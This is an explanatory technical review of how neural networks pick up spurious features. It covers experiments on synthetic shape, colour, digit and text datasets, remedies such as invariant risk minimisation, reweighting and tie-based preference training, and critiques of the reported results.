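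The individual bits were less affected. A decoder could read a single input bit from either half with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature in that half was unpredictive. This is consistent with the failure to decode the XOR. If a decoder reads each of two bits correctly 80% of the time with independent errors, their XOR is correct only 68% of the time, when both readings are right or both are wrong.

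For an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.65, Hermann and Lampinen's appendix also plots reliance and decodability throughout training, averaged over five runs, rather than only before and after it. Before training, a decoder could identify the easy feature with about 75% accuracy but could not identify the hard one. Reliance on the easy feature and its decodability both rose sharply early in training, which a comparison of only the untrained and trained networks would have missed. Both then declined as the network learned the hard feature, but stayed above chance. The network's accuracy on the hard feature was still below 80% at the end of training.

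The easy feature declines here because the network has to choose a single label. Lampinen later trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs, so that both stayed necessary. The easy feature then accounted for a growing share of the variance in the activations as the networks learned the hard one, long after they had mastered the easy one. What happens to an early feature therefore depends on whether the task still requires it.

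### Comparing the representations of different networks

Two networks can give the same answers and still have different internal activations. Comparing activations unit by unit is not meaningful, because unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another. Hermann and Lampinen used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists also use to compare networks with brain recordings. It has three steps:

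1. Show the same images to both networks and record the activations of one layer in each.
2. Within each network, calculate the dissimilarity of every pair of images as one minus the correlation between their activation patterns.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two networks' lists of dissimilarities.

A score of 1 means that the two networks agree perfectly on which images are more alike. For Trifeature, the researchers used ten images for each combination of features, or 10,000 images and about 50 million pairs. These were the mean scores over five runs per condition:

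| Networks compared | Mean similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 | 0.615–0.632 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 | 0.542–0.702 |
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 | 0.394–0.420 |

Two networks trained to classify texture were less similar to each other than two untrained networks were. A network trained on one feature was also more similar to an untrained network than to a network trained on a different feature. The training task affected the similarity scores much more than the architecture or the choice of layer did. Results on the Navon letters were broadly the same, though architecture had a slightly larger effect.

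A low score between networks trained on the same task does not have to mean that one of them has learned it badly. Hard features can have several solutions that look different internally. The supplementary material illustrates this with two tiny networks that both compute the XOR of two bits, A and B. One has a unit for "A and B" and a unit for "A or B". The other has a unit for "A but not B" and a unit for "B but not A". The distances between their activations are:

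| Pair of inputs | "And" and "or" units | "A only" and "B only" units |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | √2 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | √2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns over all six pairs is −0.8, even though the networks compute the same function. A large network probably contains some units of each type, so real scores are positive but lower than for a linear feature. In the 32-bit experiment, networks trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature were indeed much more alike than networks trained with only the hard feature.

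A second problem with the scores is that they can largely miss the harder of two features that a network computes. Hermann and Lampinen trained some networks to report both the easy and the hard feature, and these networks looked very similar to ones trained on the easy feature alone. Suppose that a network's activations contain only two independent binary features, and that the easy one accounts for ten times as much variance as the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues measured this ratio in a network that reported both features without error. The squared distance between two examples is then 10 units if they differ in the easy feature, plus 1 unit if they differ in the hard one. Across all pairs, these distances have a correlation of 10/√101, or 0.995, with those of a network that represents only the easy feature, and 1/√101, or about 0.10, with those of a network that represents only the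 hard one.

The score is therefore almost unaffected by half of what this network computes. Switching to another common measure does not solve the problem, since Hermann and Lampinen got similar results with Euclidean distance and with centered kernel alignment, another method for comparing representations. In later experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like other networks trained the same way.

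Lampinen and his co-authors showed that a feature with little variance can still determine a network's answers. They took the average difference in activations between examples with and without a feature, then added a multiple of it to the network's activations or subtracted it from them. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every example without changing its answer for the other feature, except when the change to the hard feature was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because the activations for its two values were closer together.

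## Shape datasets measured repeatedly during training

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) used simple shapes in *Curriculum Learning* to test whether the order of training examples matters. They hypothesised that a network trained on easy examples first would reach a solution faster and might also reach a better one.

*Curriculum Learning* includes a test on two sets of 32 × 32 grayscale images. According to study notes of the same title, BasicShapes contains squares, circles and equilateral triangles, while GeomShapes contains rectangles, ellipses and triangles and is harder to classify. The researchers trained on BasicShapes first and then switched to GeomShapes. The notes also describe a simpler experiment in which they sorted examples by the number of irrelevant inputs or by distance from the decision boundary, which gave significantly better results than random order.

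A square is a rectangle and a circle is an ellipse, so the classes stay the same after the switch and only the variety within each class grows. No other feature competes with shape as a predictor of class, so the datasets can show whether the order of the training images affects how well a network learns, but not which feature it learns to use.

### Four features that predict the label equally well

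In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) asked which feature a network uses when several are equally predictive. They used dSprites, a public dataset of simple shapes on a black background, with one image for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. They added four colours, which brought the total to 2,949,120 images.

They then picked three values each of colour, shape, size and orientation and made the four features vary together. For example, every image with label 1 might show a small red square within one range of angles, and every image with label 2 a medium green ellipse within another. Position varied at random. Each of the four features alone gives the right label on every training image, so the labels provide no reason to rely on one feature over another.

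The test images cover all 81 combinations of the four features. Scimeca and colleagues scored each network's answers four times, once against each feature's labels. A network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other feature, because each agrees with colour in a third of the combinations. A network that followed colour on a random 70% of the images and shape on the rest would score 80% for colour and 53% for shape.

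The researchers trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, each from ten random starts. Colour was by far the preferred feature in all three, with a score near 100%. The other features stayed at 33.3% in the fully connected network and the transformer, while the ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. When the researchers left colour out, size became the preferred feature and the rest of the ranking did not change. Colour had also dominated shape in the Trifeature images.

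These scores come from fully trained networks, so they do not show whether the networks learned colour first or later came to rely on it most. In a second experiment, which addresses this more directly, the researchers trained a ResNet on all combinations of features, labelled by one feature, so it had to use that feature. They then shifted its weights by a set distance and trained it for 50 more passes on images in which all the features agreed.

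Networks that started near a colour solution ended up using colour again even after large shifts. Those that started near a shape, size or orientation solution kept using that feature after small shifts but moved towards colour after larger ones. Shape solutions withstood larger shifts than size solutions, although the ResNet had preferred size to shape in the first experiment, so the two rankings agree only roughly.

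### The argument from parameter space

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by how many settings of a network's weights lead to each solution. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some features are simpler than others. To estimate this, the researchers looked for the smallest 20-layer ResNet that could fit each feature's labels with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation.
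2. Random weights rarely compute complex functions. In earlier theoretical work, the probability that they compute a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b). K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants.
3. Training is therefore more likely to end at weights that use a simple feature.

They also connected pairs of solutions with curves through weight space along which the network still fit the training data. On the curve from a colour solution to an orientation solution, the network relied on colour until it was close to the orientation end.

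The evidence fits this account but does not establish it. The formula in step 2 is an upper limit, so it implies that complex functions are rare, but not that any particular simple function is common. The parameter counts in step 1 come from trained networks, and a small network might be able to compute a feature that gradient descent fails to find. The counts may therefore partly measure how easy a feature is to learn, which the argument is supposed to explain. The experiment with shifted weights has the same problem, because its result also depends on gradient descent.

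### How much variance each feature takes up

For his networks that report each feature through a separate output, Lampinen measured how much of the variance in the activations each feature explained. A decoder predicts a feature from the activations, whereas this measure predicts the activations from the feature:

R² = 1 − Σ‖W·f(x) − φ(x)‖² / Σ‖φ(x)‖²

Here φ(x) is the network's activations for input x minus their average, f(x) is the feature's value, and W is the best linear fit. For a feature with two values, R² is p(1 − p)D² divided by the total variance, where p is the share of examples with one value and D is the distance between the two values' average activations.

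In the main experiment, the easy feature copied one of 32 binary inputs and the hard feature was the parity of four others. A decoder could already read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so tracking decoding accuracy during training could hardly have shown the later growth in that feature's variance.

The order of learning explains only part of the gap between the two features. Lampinen and colleagues also point to nonlinear features having more possible representations than linear ones.

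To allow for this, Lampinen gave every combination of the hard feature's inputs its own code (16 codes for a parity of four bits) and measured how much variance all the codes explained together. When the network had learned both features at once, the hard feature still explained much less variance than the easy one. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and the hard feature sometimes explained slightly more. This comparison favors the hard feature, since the codes also capture traces of single input bits that the network may carry without using.

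Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks predicted all of them perfectly. Lampinen attributes this to common features being learned earlier, because they receive more updates. But part of the difference must come from the measure. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one, so the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance even if the network separated the two values of each feature by the same distance D.

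In transformers that output several features in sequence, the features output earlier also tended to have more variance. The results could also depend on the checkpoint. With the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, the hard feature had slightly more variance at the end of training, but the easy one had dominated earlier, even after the network had learned the hard feature well.

These differences can lead a later classifier to prefer the easy feature, even when the network has learned both. Lampinen trained new classifiers on the activations of finished networks, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were weakly predictive, but relied increasingly on the easy one as both became more predictive.

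### Colour before digit on Colored MNIST

Li and colleagues use variance to explain why their networks learned colour before digit class on Colored MNIST. In their version, the digit class always gives the right label and colour matches it 90% of the time, so an ideal classifier would follow the digit, which is not the case in the original dataset. According to their theory, a network at the start of training learns fastest along the directions in which the images vary most. They calculated that differences between the two colour groups account for 25.43% of the pixel variance, and differences between the two digit groups for 16.61%.

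These figures understate the advantage of colour. Since 90% of the images in one digit group are red and 90% in the other are green, the digit groups also differ in average colour, by 0.8 times as much as the colour groups do. This alone would give the digit groups a share of about 0.8² × 25.43%, or 16.3%, so almost none of their 16.61% comes from the shapes of the digits. A network that starts with the largest differences in the pixels would therefore be unlikely to start with the digits.

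Li and colleagues also compared training on the whole dataset at every step with training on batches of 128 images. For each trained network, they calculated how each image would change the weights and plotted the results in two dimensions. The images separated by colour after full-batch training and by digit class after small-batch training. Li and colleagues conclude that full-batch training continues to strengthen the part of the network that uses colour.

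The accuracy figures suggest a smaller difference. On test images with the same 90% correlation, the full-batch network was right on 97.10% and the other on 98.06%. Colour and digit conflict in about 10% of these images. Even if all the full-batch network's errors were on conflicting images, it still followed the digit in about 71% of them. The plot shows that colour still strongly influenced the gradients, but by then the network's answers depended mostly on the digit.

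### Image generators trained on coloured shapes

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image in many small steps, to draw coloured shapes rather than classify them. Each prompt gave three binary values for shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and colour (red or blue). The 5,000 training images showed only four of the eight combinations: large red circles, and the three kinds that differ from them in one feature. The researchers then prompted the model for all eight.

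During every pass through the training data, the researchers generated 50 images and used three linear classifiers to estimate shape, size and colour. These estimates place each image in a cube with one axis per feature, so each prompt traces a path through the cube during training. If the model has learned to draw small blue triangles, the path for the prompt requesting them ends at the corresponding corner.

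The paths show that the model learned the features at different times:

- By about pass 4, it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes.
- Until about pass 10, it made most shapes red, whatever the prompt.
- Around pass 20, it could draw blue shapes in new combinations that differ from some training combination in one feature.
- Around pass 40, it could draw small blue triangles, which differ from every training combination in at least two features.

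Okawa and colleagues attribute the late learning of blue to its rarity in the training data. But if the four training combinations were equally common, blue, small shapes and triangles each appeared in a quarter of the images, so rarity alone cannot explain why colour came last. How much each feature changes the pixels may also matter, but this experiment does not vary it.

The researchers score an image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, size and colour are right. If shape and size are certainly right and the probability for colour is 0.1, the product is 0.1, while the average is 0.7. Okawa and colleagues suggest that this all-or-nothing requirement helps explain why some abilities of large models seem to appear suddenly. In a simple version of their argument, a model has a fixed chance p of learning each feature at every step and never forgets one. The probability that it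 has learned all n features after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, the probability after 20 steps is 64% for a single feature but only 26% for three. Reaching 90% takes 45 steps with one feature, 58 with two and 66 with three. The calculation is sound, but the late jump in the experiment came mainly from colour, because shape and size were already right by then and the product followed the colour curve.

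The model learned to change colour after the researchers added about 10 images of large blue circles, but it learned to change shape only once the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold.

They also trained a model on data with a spurious correlation, in which all small shapes were blue triangles. When prompted for small circles, it drew small triangles, because it had learned to draw triangles in response to "small" even when the prompt named another shape. Further training on large blue triangles did not correct this. Adding small circles instead made the model lose some of what it had learned.

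### Why the methods give different orders of learning

The classifiers above favoured colour, whereas the generator learned it last. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A classifier can reduce its error with any feature that predicts the label, so it may not need shape if it can use colour. A generator has to get shape, size and colour right in the same image, so it can't substitute one feature for another.

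The methods also measure different things. Colour can be decoded even before training, so a decoder is more useful for showing that information remains in the network after its answers stop depending on it. The variance measure can show changes after decodability has reached its maximum.

Conflict tests show when a network's answers switch from following one feature to following another. On Colored MNIST, they would show when the answers began to follow digit class instead of colour, but not whether the network had begun to represent the digits much earlier. They also miss features that affect only the network's confidence.

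Generated images show errors in each feature separately and can reveal a default, such as drawing everything in red. But a wrong image does not prove that the model lacks an ability, because the model may be able to draw a small blue triangle but not yet do so when prompted. The automatic scores are also weakened by the fact that Okawa and colleagues trained their linear classifiers on the generator's own training images, so the colour classifier had never seen a blue triangle or a small blue circle. However, the images themselves show that blue appears late, so this finding does not depend on the classifiers.

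### Making texture unreliable at the start of training

If networks learn whichever feature reduces their error first, making a spurious feature unreliable early in training might lead them to learn the core feature instead. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using images of four shapes in four textures, labeled by shape.

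A small convolutional network trained in the ordinary way, with texture highly predictive from the start, was 89.4% accurate on images with the usual correlation but 5.6% accurate on conflict images, where it followed texture 87.9% of the time. When training started with random textures, accuracy on conflict images was 81.2% and the network followed texture in 10.2% of them. A small vision transformer's accuracy on conflict images rose from 3.8% to 64.3% when training started with a mixture of images that emphasised structure.

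The comparisons and control conditions rule out several other explanations:

- **Less learning overall.** The convolutional network that started with random textures scored 0.877 on images with the usual correlation, almost as high as the one with ordinary training.
- **Poor image quality.** In one condition, the researchers degraded the images but left texture predictive. This helped less than making texture less predictive did. In a related test with textured digits, they trained linear classifiers on the activations of fixed networks. Accuracy on conflict images was 0.589 when texture matched the digit only by chance, but 0.038 with degraded images in which texture was fully predictive.
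- **Colour as a hidden cue.** In a four-class version of this test with grayscale textures, accuracy on conflict images was 0.814 when texture was 25% predictive and 0.026 when it was fully predictive.

Park and colleagues then tested how long the benefit lasts. They overlaid textures on CIFAR-10 photographs, which show ten kinds of object, and trained two convolutional networks from the beginning with different texture predictivities. Afterwards, they continued training on images in which texture was highly predictive. The table gives averages over both networks and three runs:

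| Predictivity of texture at first | Conflict accuracy before the switch | Followed texture before the switch | Conflict accuracy one pass later | Followed texture one pass later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0.305 | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.827 |
| 25% | 0.243 | 0.290 | 0.017 | 0.941 |
| 50% | 0.154 | 0.558 | 0.006 | 0.981 |
| 75% | 0.088 | 0.747 | 0.002 | 0.994 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

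The figures before the switch show only that networks rely less on texture when it is less predictive in their current training data. Early training has a lasting effect only if the difference persists after the switch, and here a single pass removed most of it. After 48 passes, every network followed texture in every conflict.

More of the benefit remained in a similar experiment with textured digits. After one pass with predictive textures, a small convolutional network still had a conflict accuracy of 0.633 if texture had been 25% predictive at first, compared with 0.032 if it had been fully predictive.

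One likely reason for the difference is how well the networks had learned the core feature before the switch. A network that recognises simple shapes or digits makes few errors, so using texture would improve its accuracy only a little. The CIFAR-10 networks classified at most about 30% of the conflict images correctly before the switch, which left many errors that texture could correct. Testing this explanation would require making the switch at different levels of accuracy on the core feature. Park and colleagues conclude that the spurious feature has to stay unreliable throughout later training too.

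## Testing remedies on data with a known answer

Park and colleagues had set the reliability of texture themselves, so they could see that a single pass of later training undid most of their remedy. More generally, a researcher who knows the core feature and the best attainable score can trace a remedy's gain or failure to its cause.

On the Colored MNIST test set, for example, a model that ignores colour can be right at most 75% of the time. A model that scores 60% could therefore improve by up to 15 percentage points without using colour. A score of 85% would be suspicious, because a model could reach it only by treating colour as evidence for the opposite label.

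### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM needs training data divided into environments, which are datasets collected under different conditions. It looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns the input into an intermediate quantity, such that the same classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every environment.

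The digit class meets this condition, but colour does not. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, so the best prediction for a red image differs between the two. Giving one training set more weight would not help, because colour is at least 80% accurate in any mixture of them.

The exact form of IRM requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. In practice, researchers use an approximation called IRMv1, which minimises

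Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ is the whole predictor, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies its outputs. The gradient is zero if no slight rescaling of the outputs would lower the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

As an example of the penalty, suppose the labels are −1 and +1 and the loss is half the squared error. A colour-only predictor that outputs 0.7 or −0.7 has too large an output for the first training set, where the best magnitude is 0.6, and too small an output for the second, where it is 0.8. Its gradients are 0.07 and −0.07, whose squares add up to a penalty of 0.0098. A digit-only predictor that outputs 0.5 or −0.5 has no penalty but a higher total loss, 0.75 against 0.51. The digit predictor therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective than this colour predictor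 only if λ is more than about 24.

The published results on Colored MNIST were:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM recovered most of the accuracy that standard training had lost. A network that ignored colour would have about the same accuracy in training and testing, so the four-point gap between the two suggests that the IRM networks still used colour a little.

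### The choice of settings

These results depend on the chosen settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment used a random search over 50 trials to arrive at a penalty weight of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 steps.

Any such search needs a criterion for choosing the best trial. A colour-only rule beats a digit-only rule on held-out training data, so choosing by accuracy on that data would reject the settings that make IRM work. Choosing by test accuracy avoids this, but it relies on knowing that the correlation reverses, which a real user would not know.

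Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared program for comparing methods on seven datasets, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. On their version of Colored MNIST, when settings were selected on the training environments, standard training and IRM both averaged about 52% accuracy over three choices of test environment. When settings were selected on the test environment, IRM led by roughly ten points. Across all seven datasets, no method clearly beat carefully tuned standard training.

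The 66.9% is the accuracy IRM can achieve with good settings. The result doesn't show how a user would find those settings without seeing the test data, but this doesn't refute the idea behind IRM.

### Six small linear problems

A failure on Colored MNIST could still come from the network, the images or the optimiser. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) removes most of these complications. Each of its problems has ten inputs, five core and five spurious, and a linear model can solve every problem. By default there are three environments with 10,000 examples each.

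1. **Causes and effects.** The core inputs cause a number that the model has to predict, and that number in turn causes the spurious inputs. In a simpler version by Arjovsky and colleagues, with one input of each kind, the best regression gives the effect a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), where σ² is a noise level that varies between environments. The weight is 0.91 at a noise level of 10 and 0.95 at 20, while the cause always deserves a weight of 1 when used alone.
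2. **Cows and camels.** The animal determines the label perfectly, and the background agrees with it in 95%, 97% and 99% of the examples. But the program multiplies the animal inputs by 0.01, so a model needs very large weights to use them.
3. **Small margin.** The core inputs separate the classes by a narrow gap that is the same in every environment. The spurious inputs separate them by a wide gap whose direction changes between environments.

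Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a fixed random rotation mixes the ten inputs. For the test data, the researchers shuffled the spurious inputs across examples, so only a model that ignores them reaches the lowest error.

They compared standard training with three remedies. Besides IRMv1, these were ANDMask, which updates a parameter only if most environments agree on the direction, and IGA, which penalises differences between the environments' gradients. An "oracle" trained on data with shuffled spurious inputs shows the attainable error. These are averages over the three environments, as squared error for the first problem and as the share of wrong answers for the others:

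| Problem | Standard | IRMv1 | ANDMask | IGA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Same, scrambled | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 44% | 45% | 0% |
| Same, scrambled | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin | 48% | 49% | 34% | 47% | 0% |
| Same, scrambled | 48% | 49% | 47% | 48% | 0% |

IRMv1 and ANDMask came close to the oracle on the first problem, which Aubin and colleagues describe as a linear relative of Colored MNIST. No method did so on the other two. IGA did worse than standard training even on the first problem, although *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) had tested it on Colored MNIST.

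Because the generator is known, it is easy to check why IRMv1 and IGA failed on cows and camels. A rule that uses only the background would be wrong on 43%, 50% and 42% of the test examples in the three environments. Both methods had exactly these error rates, so they had evidently learned only the background.

This failure is more likely due to the small scale of the animal inputs than to the choice of settings. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, that scale gives the background an amplification ratio of 100. Aubin and colleagues chose the best of 20 trials by validation error, and here the animal gives a lower validation error than the background does, so they should have found a model that had learned to use the animal if any trial had produced one.

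The small-margin problem instead arises when there are so few environments that some boundary based on the spurious inputs fits all of them and therefore looks invariant. With about six environments, one more than the number of spurious inputs, no such boundary exists, and both IRMv1 and ANDMask came close to the best possible result. Scrambling the inputs made no difference to IRMv1 but ruined ANDMask's performance, presumably because ANDMask compares gradients one parameter at a time and scrambling makes each parameter act on a mixture of inputs.

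A dataset's known answer still needs checking. The printed formula for the small-margin problem implies that a model using only the core inputs should have an error of at least about 24%, but the oracle's error was 0%. The released program presumably adds less noise than the formula specifies.

### When the data suit the method

The main danger of synthetic tests is that a remedy can succeed because the dataset satisfies the remedy's assumptions. The training sets in Colored MNIST, for example, differ in exactly the way IRM assumes.

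Small changes to the probabilities can reverse the result. In the example from Kamath and colleagues where the digit matches the label 90% of the time, a predictor can use colour and still have an IRMv1 penalty of zero. This predictor is 0.625d + 0.331c, where d is the digit class and c is the colour, each coded as −1 or +1. Its average training loss is about 0.16, compared with 0.18 for the best predictor that ignores colour, so IRMv1 selects it. Standard training gives 0.69d + 0.25c, which relies less on colour.

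When the correlation between colour and label reverses, the IRMv1 predictor's loss rises to about 0.34, compared with 0.28 for standard training. The exact form of IRM would rule out this predictor, so the failure comes from the IRMv1 approximation. Kamath and colleagues essentially reproduced the failure with neural networks on Colored MNIST images.

Solving the penalty equations shows that a predictor of this kind exists only when the digit is right more than about 85% of the time. The problem could not have appeared in the original dataset, where the digit is right 75% of the time. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, similarly found that small changes to the optimal regression can make IRMv1 unstable and sometimes worse than standard training.

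Designers can also vary the reason for the correlation. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduces three variants of Colored MNIST. In one, colour depends on whether the program flipped the label. If the two digit classes are equally common, colour then helps predict the label only in combination with the digit. In another, the program creates the correlation by selecting which images to include, and the probability of each label given the whole image is the same in every environment. A model that uses the whole image therefore already satisfies IRM's condition, which does not require it to discard colour.

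Researchers sometimes adapt a test to their method. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) tests its proposed method, ISR-Cov, on the classification problems of Aubin and colleagues. The small-margin problems violate one of ISR-Cov's assumptions, so the paper openly adds variants that satisfy it. This is a reasonable way to check a theorem, but success on the variants shows only that the method works when the assumption holds, and users also need to know how often it does.

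### Language models that switch to another cue

A remedy may also remove one shortcut and strengthen another. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested this with six datasets, each containing a core feature and two spurious cues. The remedy targets the first cue, and the second represents a cue that researchers have not noticed.

Three of the datasets use pairs of number sequences, and the model has to compare their first numbers, compare sums, or decide whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three use sentence pairs that test synonyms, logic or pronouns. The known cue is a particular word or number, such as a "1" somewhere in a sequence. The hidden cue is an overlap between the two halves of the pair, such as the same final number.

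One remedy, reweighting, multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the known cue gives to the correct label. If the cue is 90% reliable, the weight is 0.1 for an example the cue predicts correctly, 0.5 for one without the cue, and 0.9 for one the cue gets wrong. Training then depends mostly on examples where the known cue is absent or wrong, but the hidden cue still helps predict the label in those examples.

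The table shows results for BERT, a 2018 language model, before and after reweighting. The first two columns give the share of predictions that agree with the cue, where 50% means the cue has no influence. The last column gives accuracy on examples with neither cue.

| Task | Known cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 98.6% → 50.1% | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
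| Sums | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 90.4% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Divisibility | 97.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonyms | 90.2% → 48.6% | 75.0% → 99.9% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logic | 84.7% → 49.2% | 63.7% → 90.4% | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Pronouns | 92.4% → 47.4% | 72.7% → 100.0% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Reweighting removed the known cue's influence on every task, which counts as success by the usual measure. But reliance on the hidden cue rose on all six tasks, and accuracy without cues hardly changed. On the logic task, the model still followed the hidden cue in most cases where it was present, even though it solved the task almost perfectly without cues.

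Ravichander and colleagues' claim that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden cue holds for reweighting and product of experts, but not for confidence regularisation. Product of experts trains the model jointly with a predictor that knows only the targeted cue. Confidence regularisation makes the model less certain on examples with the known cue, and with this method reliance on the hidden cue fell on three of the six tasks.

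They then removed the hidden cue from the data. On the greater-number task, reweighting now raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%, so a remedy can help when the model can learn the task and has no other shortcut. On divisibility and pronouns, accuracy stayed near 50% with every method. This result reflects the limits of BERT with this training data, and a stronger model might well learn the pronoun task.

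### When the core feature is hard to find

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove that a remedy can fail even if the data contain enough information to identify the core feature, assuming that a certain search problem is hard. In their construction, the label depends on a hidden combination of a few inputs out of many. An exhaustive search finds the combination from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve the problem assumed to be hard.

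The proof depends on that assumption, which the paper does not derive from better-known hardness results. The proof also has less to do with spurious features than the title suggests. Its construction adds a single spurious input, which is easy to detect because its correlation with the label changes between environments. The hard part is finding the core feature, as in the parity datasets.

The experiments use a simpler setting with 20 inputs, four of them core, and four environments. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search is feasible here because there are only 4,845 sets of four inputs to try. With 200 inputs, 40 of them core, there would be about 2 × 10⁴² sets.

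Zhou and colleagues also changed one property at a time and measured the share of core inputs that a method correctly selected:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between environments, 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% | 100% |
| Number of examples, 200 to 2,000 | 70% | 100% |
| Number of core inputs, 8 to 3 | 73% | 100% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, 1 to 10 | 75% | 93% |

With very similar environments, the method did no better than chance, since choosing four of the 20 inputs at random would also find 20% of the core ones. In one version of the theory, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between environments, so halving that difference quadruples the number needed. If the environments do not differ at all, no amount of data is enough.

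The paper's results on Colored MNIST are harder to interpret. Some scores exceed 75%, so this version apparently lacks the label noise of the original, and its scores can't be compared with the original's. IRM raised worst-group accuracy from 54% to 61% when the training environments had the same colour correlation, and from 76% to 84% when their correlations differed by 0.8. The gain was almost as large in the first case, where the environments contained no information about which feature to ignore, so much of it must have some other cause, perhaps a general restraining effect of the penalty.

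A simpler explanation for the improvement in standard training, from 54% to 76%, is that increasing the difference between the training sets also weakened the colour shortcut. If two equally large sets differ by 0.8 in how often colour matches the label, colour matches the label at most 60% of the time in the pooled data.

### Preferences with a known utility

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses, one of which a person preferred. The model may then learn to favour traits, such as length, that correlate with preference but don't make a response better. In ordinary preference data, nobody knows the true quality of each response. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a purpose-built task in which a formula sets the true quality.

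The model recommends one of two hotels. A hotel's utility is the sum of three terms plus random noise:

- 10 minus the distance in miles, but at least 0
- 10 minus the price in dollars divided by 50, but at least 0
- 5 for three or more stars, or −10 for fewer

A hotel 5.7 miles away that costs $101 and has 4.5 stars therefore scores 4.3 + 7.98 + 5 = 17.28 before noise. Each description also contains seven spurious fields, such as the building's age and the number of employees. In 85% of the training descriptions, these fields look better as the hotel's utility rises.

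The remedy adds "ties", which are pairs of descriptions of the same hotel that differ only in the spurious fields. Each version is labelled the winner half the time, so the labels favour neither. Moya and colleagues show that a tie has no effect if the model already rates both versions equally, and they select the ties whose two versions the model rates most differently.

They tested a Llama model with one billion parameters on three kinds of data. In the first, the spurious fields were correlated with utility as in training. In the second, they were independent of utility, and in the third, the correlation was reversed.

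| Training data | As in training | Independent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 97.8% | 73.4% | 30.5% |
| 500 random ties | – | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| 500 selected ties | – | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| All 2,000 ties | 97.9% | 95.8% | 95.3% |

The test with independent fields checks whether the model improved on the reversed data only because its shortcut had reversed. A model that scored hotels higher when their spurious fields looked worse would do well on the reversed data but lose accuracy when the fields carried no information. Accuracy rose on both tests, so the ties reduced the shortcut instead of reversing it.

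A third measure is the average squared difference between a model's ratings of tied descriptions. With all the ties, it rose from 27.4 to 32.8 for models that continued training from the earlier checkpoint instead of starting again, even though their accuracy on independent fields also rose, from 73.4% to 86.9%. The measure depends on the overall scale of the ratings, so doubling every rating would quadruple it without changing any choices. The increase therefore doesn't prove that these models relied more on the spurious fields relative to the core ones, but it does mean that higher accuracy alone isn't evidence that they had stopped using the spurious fields.

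These data also suit the method, because the program that creates the ties changes exactly the seven fields that the researchers made spurious and leaves the utility untouched. In a second task, they inserted blue diamond emojis into real responses from a safety dataset and made ties by deleting the emojis. Accuracy on reversed data was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones, a smaller advantage than on the hotel data. To apply the method to a trait such as flattery, someone would first have to identify the trait as spurious and then find a way to remove it from a response without making the response better or worse.

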